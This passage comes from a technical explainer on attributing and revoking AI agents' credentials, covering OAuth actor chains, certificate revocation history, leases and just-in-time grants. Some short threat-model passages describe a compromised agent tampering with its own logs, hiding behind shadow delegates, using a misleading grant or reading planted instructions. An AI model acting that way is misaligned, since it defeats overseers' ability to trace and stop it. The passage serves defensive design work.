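  "aud": "https://repo.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "docs:read docs:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planner"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The outer `act` field contains the current actor, the worker. Each nested `act` contains an earlier actor, so any actors before the planner would be nested inside the planner's field.

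The standard lets the repository base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The repository can therefore have a rule that lets the worker write to `docs/` for Ana. But if Ana suspects the planner and tells the repository to refuse any request that came through it, the repository can't do so without violating the standard, because the planner is now an earlier actor.

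Ana can stop new exchanges at the authorization server instead, because the planner is still the current actor in the token the worker presents. This doesn't affect tokens the worker already has. An exchange doesn't closely link the old and new tokens, and under the standard, each implementation decides whether revoking one affects the other.

Ana can limit who becomes an actor. A token can have a `may_act` field that identifies a party allowed to act for its subject, and the server can check this field before an exchange. The server should also identify the program requesting the exchange, because otherwise a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others.

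### When the log shows only Ana

Jones and colleagues distinguish this kind of delegation from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Ana. If the worker sends the server a subject token and no actor token, delegation is impossible, and the result looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://repo.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "docs:read docs:write"
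}
```

The request appears to come from Ana, so the repository's log will show that she wrote the bad line. The authorization server may have recorded which program requested the token, but the standard doesn't require it to pass that information on. Even when the worker sends an actor token, the server can leave it out of the result.

Impersonation makes the worker harder to identify afterwards, but it doesn't have to give the worker more access than delegation would, because it can still be limited to a short time, a narrow scope or a single use.

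Agents often impersonate people without any exchange, because their users give them a password or an existing login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that this is equivalent to giving another person your password. Investigators then can't tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. The foundation's comment cites reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email and document systems this way.

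A ban on delegation can make the problem worse. Karp warned in his talk that people who can't delegate will share their credentials. If Ana's repository won't issue the worker its own token, the planner is likely to share its token with the worker, and the log will attribute both agents' actions to the planner.

### Proposals for agent identity

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and others, argues that a service should be able to verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The person would issue a credential for this purpose. According to *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a version of the paper for a machine learning conference, the credential would contain the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user,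 and signatures. South and the others think existing methods, such as those that let a calendar app read someone's appointments, need little change to support this.

Existing methods have more gaps when authority passes through a chain of agents. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path. They propose six profiles. In the simplest, a token declares the full path, part of it or only the current actor, while others add verification. Disclosing less of the path helps keep a company's internal arrangements private, but it gives Ana less information after an incident.

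*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes using the same actor format in several kinds of token, including the Transaction Token, which carries information about the original request along a chain of internal services. The repository must still trust the issuer, because it could not detect the omission if the authorization server left the planner out of the JSON record above. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), proposes receipts that would give the repository separately signed evidence for each earlier step.

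The formatting service adds another difficulty, because it belongs to a different company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, writes that existing tokens were designed for one organisation and a few steps of delegation. The drafts cited here are all individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised token exchange. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF had not adopted any of these as a standard.

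The Decentralized Identity Foundation, the industry group that Karp has been helping, has a task force on delegated authority. Its work is also unfinished, and its *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* was still a pre-draft with no abstract. A companion document, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, is further along. It describes a real certificate system that signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this by using one signature to cover both. For Ana, this means that a valid delegation chain on one line of a log doesn't prove that it authorized the write on the next. Zhou and Zhang mention AIP, a design for agents that also uses signed credentials to bind authority to a specific call.

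NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, which drew about 650 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets are that each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and that there should be a tamper-evident record the agent can't change, among others. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every tenet.

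### The credential, the agent and the responsible party

Suppose the repository's log contains the worker's name next to the bad line. From this, Ana can tell which credential the repository accepted, but she still has to find out which running program used it and who is responsible for what that program did.

| How the write reached the repository | What the log shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
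| With Ana's own login | Ana | Whether Ana or any of her agents wrote it |
| With a copy of the planner's token | Planner | Whether another agent wrote it |
| With an exchanged token that records actors | Ana, worker, planner | Whether the issuer left anyone out, and which copy of the worker wrote it |
| Through a Horton introduction | Worker, introduced by the planner | Whether the worker is the planner under another name |

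Even a unique credential may identify the job better than it identifies the program. The worker has one grant from the planner and one from the release agent. If it uses the right grant for each job, the log shows which job led to the write. Karp compares this to a consultant who uses each client's permission only for that client's work, so that the bills are correct. He describes using the wrong permission as a simple bug, but an attacker who controls the worker could deliberately use the wrong grant to make a change look like part of the release.

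Twenty copies of the worker could also share a name and a key. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity lets Ana compare the worker's behaviour across months, but it doesn't distinguish between its copies. An identity for each run does, but it is of little use a week later unless somebody recorded who started that run, and with which model and instructions. Ana could log both, but she would then have more records and keys to keep.

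If the worker sends its token to the formatting service instead of exchanging it, the service will be missing from the log, and the last recorded actor will still be the worker. Bucci and colleagues call such a helper a "shadow delegate". It can't exceed the worker's authority, but the audit log shows only normal activity by an authorised agent. Links in the chain can also be lost later, when short-lived agents shut down and their records disappear. Signed certificates contain the chain. For opaque tokens, Karp notes, the chain is in a table at the server that exchanges them, so Ana depends on that server's operator to keep the table.

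A log is also weak evidence if the agent under review can write to it. If the planner runs under Ana's account and the log is a file in that account, the planner can delete its own entries. Including in each entry a hash of the one before makes a deletion detectable. But the planner could rewrite the whole file and recompute every hash, so the latest hash has to be stored where the planner can't change it. A simpler solution is for the repository to write the log on its own server and give agents no access to it. An agent's explanation of why it made a change is still useful, but Ana should store it separately and treat it as a claim. NIST plans to study what monitoring and logs should contain for AI incidents, including evidence of where data and actions came from, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

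Suppose a complete log shows that the worker wrote the line. The planner may have told it to, a file from the formatting service may have contained hidden instructions, or the worker's model may have made a mistake. A delegation chain shows who had authority to write, but not who asked for this line. To find that out, Ana needs the messages the agents exchanged and the files they read.

Bucci and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an agent, only the person or institution behind it, so the record also has to lead back to them. They mention that in human organisations, people by default answer for what their delegates do unless they can meaningfully assign the responsibility to somebody else. Under that rule, Ana answers to her users for the planner and the worker. The company behind the formatting service answers to her only if she can show that its program caused the change.

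The law is less settled. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a 2026 conference panel about liability, which noted that the existing law of delegation developed around human representatives, such as estate agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the panel, said that for now people rely on credit card rules for protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. A change to Ana's source code involves no card payment, so those rules wouldn't help her.

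## What certificate revocation on the web shows

Once Ana knows which credential to withdraw, the revocation has to reach every server that accepts it. Websites have had this problem with their certificates for decades, and because certificates are public, researchers have been able to measure how well revocation works.

A web certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority (CA) that a public key belongs to a domain name. When a browser connects to a site, it checks the CA's signature and makes the server prove it has the matching private key.

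A browser can verify a certificate without contacting the certificate authority (CA) that issued it, so the CA has no chance to object to a bad certificate. If a thief copies a site's private key, the thief can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, which may be a year away. An owner may also need to revoke a certificate after selling the domain, and a CA may discover that it issued one without proper checks. A stolen CA key is worse, because any CA can issue certificates for any domain.

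For revocation to work, the site's administrator has to request it, the CA has to publish it, and the browser has to fetch that information and refuse the certificate. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes a stalemate in which administrators argue that they needn't revoke because browsers rarely check, and browser makers argue that they needn't check because administrators rarely revoke.

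### Asking the certificate authority

The oldest method is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a file that the CA signs and publishes. It contains the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time it was revoked, and sometimes the reason. Each certificate includes the web address of its list, so the browser can download the list and look for the serial number.

Liu and colleagues collected 2,800 of these lists. Entries averaged 38 bytes, and half the lists were under 900 bytes, but the small lists covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser had to download 51 KB, and the largest list was 76 MB. A browser can reuse its copy, but 95% of lists expired in less than 24 hours, and a stored copy lacks any revocations made since the download. CAs can split their lists to make them smaller, but GoDaddy had 322 lists and the one for its average certificate was still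 over 1 MB.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about one certificate. The CA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser can reuse, typically for days. A query and its answer usually total less than 1 KB. But the browser has to wait for the answer before it loads the page, and the CA learns which site the visitor is opening. CAs also have to answer queries for a large share of the world's web visits. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025).

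With OCSP stapling, the website's server fetches the signed answer and sends it along with the certificate. This avoids most of the delay, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting. However, the original version covered only the site's own certificate, not the CA certificates above it, and each site's administrator had to turn stapling on. In March 2015, only 2.6% of the servers that Liu and colleagues examined supported it. They estimated that connecting to each server only once missed about 18% of the servers that supported stapling.

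A thief who runs a fake site with a stolen key can leave out the stapled answer. A certificate extension called Must-Staple was meant to prevent this by telling browsers to reject the certificate if no answer comes with it. But browsers then also reject the real site's certificate if its server can't get a fresh answer from the CA. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an earlier study that found the CAs' OCSP servers too unreliable to support Must-Staple.

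### When no answer arrives

If a browser can't reach the CA to check for revocation, it has to either accept the certificate or refuse to load the site. Most browser makers chose to accept it, a policy called soft-fail, because otherwise an outage at a CA would make every site that uses it unreachable, and users would blame the browser.

Suppose a thief has the private key of the site that hosts Ana's repository and controls the wireless network in a café where she works. He redirects her browser to his own server, which presents the stolen certificate. Her browser sends the CA an OCSP query, but he blocks it, and the browser accepts the certificate without an answer. The thief had to control Ana's connection to use the stolen certificate against her, and that control also lets him block the check. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* credits this argument to Adam Langley, a Google engineer.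 A soft-fail check can still catch a revoked certificate that a careless administrator has left in place, but it does not stop the attackers whom revocation is most needed to stop.

Liu and colleagues wanted browsers to refuse a certificate when they could not check whether it had been revoked. They accepted that this would make CAs' servers tempting targets for attackers, but argued that CAs could spread copies of their revocation lists and status responses across many machines, and that lost business would push unreliable CAs to improve.

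Researchers installed their own root certificate in 30 combinations of browser and operating system and ran 244 tests, some with revoked certificates and others with certificates whose revocation information was unavailable. No browser passed every test with its default settings. Firefox ignored certificate revocation lists (CRLs). Chrome ran full checks only for extended-validation certificates, which CAs issue after a more thorough check of the owner's identity. If no revocation information was available for a site's own certificate, Internet Explorer 11 rejected the certificate and version 10 warned the user, while the other browsers generally accepted it. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Android's browsers requested stapled revocation statuses but ignored them when the status was "revoked".

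Those versions are long out of date, but *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes soft-fail as the behaviour of most browsers that use OCSP.

### Lists sent to the browser in advance

A browser that has already downloaded the revocation data can check a certificate without contacting anyone else. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi therefore can't block the check, though someone who controls a victim's connection for weeks could hold back updates to the data.

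Google introduced such a list for Chrome in 2013, called a CRLSet. Google's software collects CRLs every few hours, leaves out any with too many entries, and keeps only revocations with certain reason codes. In 2015, Google capped the file at 250 KB, which severely limited its coverage. Liu and colleagues found 11.5 million revocations in CRLs, of which 0.35% ever appeared in a CRLSet. Coverage was better for the top 1,000 domains, where CRLSets included 41 of 392 revoked certificates. Revocations that Google included usually appeared within two days, but Google removed some before their certificates expired, a median of 187 days early.

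Firefox now uses a complete list of revoked certificates, called CRLite, which relies on filters. A filter stores a set of items compactly but sometimes matches an item that isn't in the set. A basic filter is a row of bits. To add a certificate, a program calculates several positions from the certificate's details and switches on the bits there. If any of a certificate's bits is off, the certificate isn't in the set. If they are all on, it probably is, but adding other certificates may have switched on the same bits.

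Mozilla can correct these false alarms in advance, because CAs record certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs and Mozilla can test all of them. The original design worked like this:

1. Mozilla puts every revoked certificate in a first filter.
2. It looks up every valid certificate in that filter and puts the accidental matches in a second filter.
3. It looks up the revoked certificates in the second filter, puts the accidental matches in a third, and continues until no errors remain.

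Firefox checks a certificate against each filter in turn until one doesn't match. If the first filter doesn't match, the certificate is valid. If the first matches and the second doesn't, the certificate is revoked, and the result keeps alternating with each further filter.

Mozilla found that this version needed too much bandwidth and replaced it with a more compact two-level structure. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox now downloads about 300 KB a day, compared with 300 MB for one copy of all the CRLs. Recent CRLSets are 600 KB and include about 1% of revocations. Mozilla includes every revocation because about half have no reason code, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite's share of Firefox's revocation checks rose from zero to 80%.

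CRLite updates every 12 hours, so a thief can use a stolen key for at least part of that time after the owner reports it. CRLite also covers only certificates in the public logs. In the design that Insufficient Coffee (2020) described, Mozilla automatically dropped any CA whose CRLs had problems until the CA fixed them. Mozilla turned CRLite on for desktop users in Firefox 137 but has not yet done so for phones.

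### What administrators did after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library. An attacker could read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time without leaving a trace, and that memory might include the server's private key. Every affected site needed to update OpenSSL, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old one. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, used the bug as a natural experiment because they knew which certificates should have been revoked, which researchers usually don't.

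The researchers used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to April 2014, and kept 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular domains. To identify servers that had been vulnerable but had since been patched, they looked for a combination of features that the affected OpenSSL versions share with the patched release. This would wrongly count a server upgraded directly from an older, unaffected version to the patched release, but they expected few such cases. The method identified 98% of the servers that another team had already confirmed as vulnerable.

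Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, about 10% of the affected certificates were still on vulnerable servers, so most administrators had updated their software. But 73% of the 107,712 vulnerable certificates hadn't been replaced, and 87% hadn't been revoked. Even among certificates replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% were not revoked, so anyone with the old key could still impersonate the site. In 4% of these replacements, the administrator reused the old key, which made the new certificate as unsafe as the old one.

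Because 95% of CAs had signed a new revocation list within the previous 24 hours, infrequent updates didn't cause the delay. Revocations dropped at weekends, which suggests the delay came from waiting for people to act. They may have been administrators who hadn't reported their keys or CA staff who hadn't added entries to the lists, but the scans couldn't show which. Without revocation, a fifth of the replaced certificates would stay valid for two years or more.

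Revocation remained rare after Heartbleed. Liu and colleagues followed about five million certificates until March 2015 and found that more than 8% of the unexpired ones had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1%. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* cites a similar share, 1.29%, for periods without a mass revocation.

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) measured what happens to certificates after a domain's registration lapses. It found 675,000 such certificates that had expired or been revoked during the six-month study. Most had lasted close to 90 days, the standard lifetime at Let's Encrypt, because hardly anybody revokes a certificate when a domain lapses. The study was too short to follow one-year certificates for their full lifetime, so it probably understates how long some certificates last.

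When a hosting company obtains certificates for its customers, it holds the private keys and manages the requests. *Managed TLS Under Migration* reports that these customers generally have no direct way to revoke the certificates. One certificate can also cover domains with different owners, so revoking it for one owner may break the others' sites.

### DigiCert's 24 hours

In July 2024, the CA DigiCert found that it had been checking some customers' domains incorrectly. Customers can prove that they control a domain by adding a random code to its records in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. In one form of this check, the code has to begin with an underscore so that it can't match a real web address. According to DigiCert (2024), one path through a system it began building in 2019 neither added the underscore nor checked for it. The mistake affected about 0.4% of the relevant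 domain checks. The codes were so long that an accidental match was almost impossible, but the rules had no exception for that.

Those rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers. They require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it can't rely on the domain check. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* gives the totals as 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers.

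DigiCert reported the problem at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but took until 22:36 to pull the list of affected certificates and warn customers, according to an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley, 2024). It started the 24-hour clock for revocation at 22:36. In the discussion under the report, the company explained that only one team could search its certificate database and this team wasn't readily available.

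The next day, a customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court. A judge in Utah, without hearing from DigiCert, temporarily barred it from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Other customers who ran critical infrastructure told DigiCert that they couldn't replace all their certificates in time without interrupting essential services. In *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that websites and applications might be disrupted.

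DigiCert asked the browser makers for their views. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks. DigiCert then extended the deadline to five days. After it made an exception for one customer, many others asked for one, and its staff couldn't tell which requests were justified. DigiCert delayed revocation for everyone who hadn't finished replacing their certificates, and revoked the last web certificates on 3 August.

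Some customers mistook the warning email for a phishing attempt, and others never logged in to see the notice. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Even some with automated systems couldn't meet the deadline, which DigiCert attributed to the slow adoption of ARI, a protocol that lets a CA tell a customer's software to renew early. Commenters on the bug tracker criticized DigiCert, and one argued that it should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline, but it would also have taken thousands of sites offline without notice over a fault that nobody is known to have exploited.

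Revoking a certificate authority's own certificate would break every site that depends on it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "too big to be revoked" problem.

### Shorter lifetimes

Since then, the industry has been moving away from live checks. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only CRLs. Aas gives privacy as the main reason and the cost of running the service as another. *Ending OCSP*, from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, says that Let's Encrypt had begun refusing requests for Must-Staple certificates in May. Firefox planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142. Website hosts have followed, and WPVIP's *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) recommends CRLs, CRLite and shorter-lived certificates instead.

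Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half that lifetime on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, the longest allowed until recently, and about three days for the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt now offers. The 24-hour revocation rule that caused DigiCert so much trouble doesn't apply to short-lived certificates.

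The CA/Browser Forum has voted to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of this schedule with a plan for 45-day certificates, which de Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. Replacing a certificate by hand every few weeks is impractical, so the schedule will push administrators to automate. That is one reason DigiCert supported shorter lifetimes. Mozilla also supported them, partly because CRLite can drop a revoked certificate once it expires.

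### Which lessons apply to agents

Dave Levin, who worked on both the Heartbleed and browser studies, said in the University of Maryland's *Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Use of Certificates for Web Security* (2015) that he hoped designers of other systems would consider how administrators are likely to behave. Ana's company is likely to repeat some of the same mistakes. If Ana replaces the planner's leaked key but leaves it active, she makes the same mistake as the administrators who replaced their certificates after Heartbleed without revoking the old ones. She may also hesitate to disable a key that several agents share, because she doesn't know what will break.

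Some agent systems also accept credentials when a revocation check fails, as Legant does by default when its revocation list gets old. This is less dangerous than in a browser, because the repository makes the check and the planner usually can't cut the repository's connection to the revocation service. But the planner might be able to overload that service, and an ordinary outage would have the same effect. Ana can set the repository to refuse requests when the check fails, which is how macaroons with third-party caveats already work, much like certificates with Must-Staple. Her agents would then stop working during an outage, but that is much easier to accept than millions of people losing access to websites.

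Stale copies can be a problem even when one organisation runs everything. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that automatically disconnects suspicious devices from a network and revokes their certificates. The server that admits devices regularly fetched the latest CRL but read it into memory only at startup. Reloading the server's settings didn't help, so it would have kept accepting a revoked device until somebody restarted it. The designers found this in laboratory tests and made the system restart the server after each update. Ana could run a similar test by revoking a spare agent's credential and checking whether the repository still accepts it.

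In other ways, Ana's problem is much easier than the web's. If her company issues the credentials and runs the repository, it doesn't have to persuade rival browser makers to check anything. A list of 10,000 revoked credentials, at 38 bytes each, would take up 380 KB, so it needs no special compression. Live checks raise no privacy objection, because the company already records which agents use its repository. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a design for mobile phone networks that uses this kind of control. The operator sends the numbers of revoked certificates to all its components, which check certificates against them locally. A component still accepts a revoked certificate until the next update reaches it.

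The web's time scales don't suit agents. A 12-hour delay is good for a browser, but a planner that writes to the repository every ten seconds could make 4,320 changes in that time. A website needs a valid certificate for as long as it exists, but Ana's worker may need access for only ten minutes, so its credential can expire long before a 47-day certificate would, and even before a revocation list would normally be updated.

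The formatting service is more like a browser, because the company that runs it checks the worker's credentials on its own servers. Ana's company can revoke a credential, but it can't make the other company fetch the revocation or act on it. *Atlas* (2026) offers a partial solution for connected devices from different manufacturers. A central service publishes a compressed filter of revoked devices for each manufacturer, much as Mozilla does for websites, and other companies' systems subscribe to the filters and check them locally. This works only if those companies keep their copies up to date.

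Website owners have a similar problem when they let a content delivery network, a company that serves copies of their pages, act in their name. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) calls short-lived delegations the simplest solution, because they expire without any status check. An owner who wants to revoke a delegation before it expires can publish its status in the domain's DNS records, but this adds a lookup to each connection. If Ana's company published the status of the worker's credential this way, the formatting company would still have to look it up. If the credential lasted only an hour, the worker could keep using the service for at most an hour after Ana revoked it, even if the formatting company never checked.

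## Expiry, leases and just-in-time grants

Expiry limited the damage in the formatting company's case because nobody had to deliver a revocation. Ana's company puts an end time in the credential, and each service that receives it checks that time against its own clock. Such a grant is called a lease if the holder can renew it. An agent that still needs access asks the issuer for a new term, and Ana can stop the agent by having the issuer refuse.

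### Leases on files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied the idea to a different problem. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and a copy became outdated when somebody else changed the original. Under a lease, the server agrees not to change a file for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. During that time the workstation can reread its copy without contacting the server. Afterwards it has to ask for an extension. If another user wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server makes the change once that lease runs out, so the delay is at most ten seconds.

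Ana's leases restrict the holder instead of protecting its copy, but they expire in the same way. Both sides know when the right ends, even if they can't reach each other.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should last. Suppose a workstation reads a file R times a second and holds each lease for t seconds. One read triggers a request to the server, and the next R × t reads are free. For a file that nobody else is using, the checking traffic falls to this fraction of what it would be without leases:

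1 / (1 + R × t)

In V, the experimental operating system Gray and Cheriton studied, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to about 10% of its level without leases. A five-minute lease would cut it to 0.4%, but the server's total traffic would barely fall any further. Checking made up 30% of that total without leases, and the ten-second lease already brought the total within 5% of what a lease that never expired would achieve. The measurements came from one workstation recompiling one program, and Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that there was little experience of leases in real use.

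Leases depend on clocks. If the repository's clock runs three minutes slow, a token meant to last five minutes works for eight.

### Exposure against renewals

Suppose every token lasts for a time L. As with a stolen certificate key, a copy taken at a random moment works for L/2 on average and L at most. If N agents each renew when their token runs out, the issuer handles N/L renewals per unit of time. For 10,000 agents:

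| Token lifetime | Average use of a stolen token | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 167 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 1,000 |

Multiplying the exposure by the renewal rate gives N/2 whatever the lifetime, so halving the exposure doubles the renewals. Thirty-three renewals a second is a light load. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used in 2014, creating 33 RSA signatures would have taken about 15 milliseconds. Renewals can bunch together, though. If a scheduler starts all 10,000 agents at 9:00, they will all ask for new tokens at 9:05 unless each one varies its timing.

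These figures apply to a thief who copied one token and can't renew it. An attacker who controls the planner receives every new token until Ana stops the renewals, so the exposure is the time she takes to notice plus L/2. If she takes six hours, cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the exposure from six and a half hours to just over six.

Short leases also help Ana find out who has access. Every valid five-minute token was issued or renewed in the last five minutes, so the issuer's records from that period list every agent it gave one to. They don't list agents that received a copy of a token from another agent.

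### Checking at each use

Alternatively, tokens can last longer, and the repository can check whether they have been revoked. OAuth supports both approaches. An agent typically has a short-lived access token, which it sends to the repository, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server to get the next access token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a request that cancels either kind. It is meant mainly for programs that have finished with a token, for example because the user has logged out, and the server accepts it only from the program to which it issued the token. Ana therefore can't use it to cancel the planner's token unless she has the planner's credentials. Otherwise she needs an administrative function, which the standard allows for but doesn't define. The server also gives the same success reply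 for an invalid token, so a script that sends a mistyped token appears to have worked.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommend the same for access tokens. If a server can't cancel access tokens, the planner's last one works until it expires. If it can, the effect depends on how the repository checks tokens. When the token refers to a record at the authorization server, the repository has to look it up and will find the cancellation. When the token contains everything the repository needs, the repository has no reason to contact the server and may keep accepting the token until it expires.

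*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the lookup. The repository sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. If it is, the reply can include the token's scope, subject and expiry time. The server should not explain why a token is inactive, so that it discloses no more than the repository needs.

If 10,000 agents each call the repository every ten seconds, checking every call takes 1,000 lookups a second. The repository can reduce this by reusing each answer for a minute, but Richer warns that a revoked token keeps working until the stored answer expires. As with one-minute tokens, there are up to 167 requests a second, and a revoked agent keeps access for about 30 seconds on average. In effect, a stored answer is a lease that the repository grants itself. The main practical difference from one-minute tokens is that idle agents cause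 no lookups.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a draft standard that was awaiting publication, reduces the traffic much further. The issuer gives each token a position in a row of bits, and the bit at that position shows whether the token is still valid. The issuer signs and compresses the row, and the repository downloads it and checks any number of tokens against it. For 10,000 tokens, the row takes 1,250 bytes before compression. With more than one bit per token, the issuer can also mark tokens as suspended, which would suit Ana while she is still investigating. But since the issuer assigns the positions, the planner can't create a token for the worker offline and have it covered by the list.

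A status list also goes out of date. The draft recommends that each list include the number of seconds a service may keep it before fetching a new one, according to an IETF review that quotes the draft.

The issuer can also notify other organisations of a revocation as it happens. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for exchanging security events between organisations. One of them, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, includes a "session revoked" event and covers "human or robotic users". According to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM, the sender signs each event and either pushes it to the receiver or waits for the receiver to collect it. If the formatting company has agreed to receive events, it could learn within seconds that Ana has dropped the worker, but it would still have to act on the event.

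The table compares the methods for 10,000 agents that each make a call every ten seconds.

| Method | Traffic at the issuer | How long revoked access lasts | If the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | 33 renewals a second | 2.5 minutes on average, 5 at most | Agents stop as their tokens run out |
| Lookup at every call | 1,000 a second | Until the next call | Every call fails at once |
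| Lookup, answers kept for a minute | Up to 167 a second | About 30 seconds, 1 minute at most | Calls fail within a minute |
| Status list fetched every minute | One download a minute for each server that checks tokens | About 30 seconds, plus the time to publish | Depends on whether the repository accepts an old list |
| Pushed events | One message per revocation for each receiver | Delivery time, or until expiry if the message is lost | Agents continue, but new revocations don't arrive |

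Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases, since agents usually have a network connection, but they also keep tokens short-lived. The check detects a revocation quickly, and expiry limits the damage if the check fails or a message is lost.

### Cutting off a cloud session

Cloud platforms need to stop sessions whose credentials they have already handed out. When an agent takes on a role in AWS, it receives temporary credentials that can last up to 12 hours, and an administrator can't delete them from the agent's memory. Instead, the administrator adds a denial to the role:

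```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T10:05:00Z" }
  }
}
```

AWS then refuses every request from a session that began before 10:05. As with the version numbers in KeyKOS, one change cuts off all of these sessions, however many there are. If the planner and the release agent share a role, both lose access. The planner can still start a new session at 10:06 unless Ana separately removes its permission to take on the role.

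### Access only when a job needs it

A planner that renews its token all day has permanent access in practice, even if no token lasts more than five minutes. Just-in-time access removes the permission between jobs. The agent requests it when a job requires it, a person or an automated policy check approves or denies the request, and the grant covers that job for a short time. If Ana's release agent needs ten minutes once a week to publish, it would hold the right to publish for about 0.1% of the week. Someone who stole its credentials at a random moment would almost certainly be unable to publish anything.

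An attacker who controls the release agent can still request the right, and a policy that accepts any plausible explanation will grant it. The decision should therefore depend on something the agent can't produce itself, such as an approved release in Ana's calendar.

Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example includes such a decision. At first the agents may search and reserve but not pay. The coordinator then shows the user the complete plan. If the user approves it, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow payment, with more precise amounts. If the user changes the plan, the coordinator revokes the old tokens and issues new ones with revised limits.

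### Grants that end with a subtask

A fixed time limit is a crude way to end a grant because jobs vary in length. A ten-minute grant may expire before a difficult change is finished, or stay active for nine minutes after an easy one is done. PORTICO, the system for coding agents described in the preprint *Lingering Authority*, ends a grant when the work that justified it is finished.

A person first writes a task contract, which sets out the files and tools available from the start, those that the agent may request, the events that end each grant, and what is forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's interface and carry it through to a second file:

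1. The agent starts with the interface file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO creates handles that the agent can use from its next turn. The request itself doesn't open the file.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
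5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

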